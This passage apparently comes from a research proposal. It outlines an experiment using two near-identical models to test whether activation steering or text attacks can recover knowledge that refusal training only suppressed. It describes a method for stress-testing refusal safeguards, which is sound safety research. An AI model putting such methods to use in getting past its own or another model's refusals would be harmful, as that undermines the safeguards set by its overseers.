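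Researchers could also test whether steering brings back behaviour the model had already learned. They could train two models identically, except that only one sees a particular set of harmless, specialised facts, and then teach both to refuse questions about those facts. If steering produced correct answers only from the model that had seen the facts, the refusal training must have left that knowledge in place. Testing both models with text attacks would then show whether an ordinary user could reach it.
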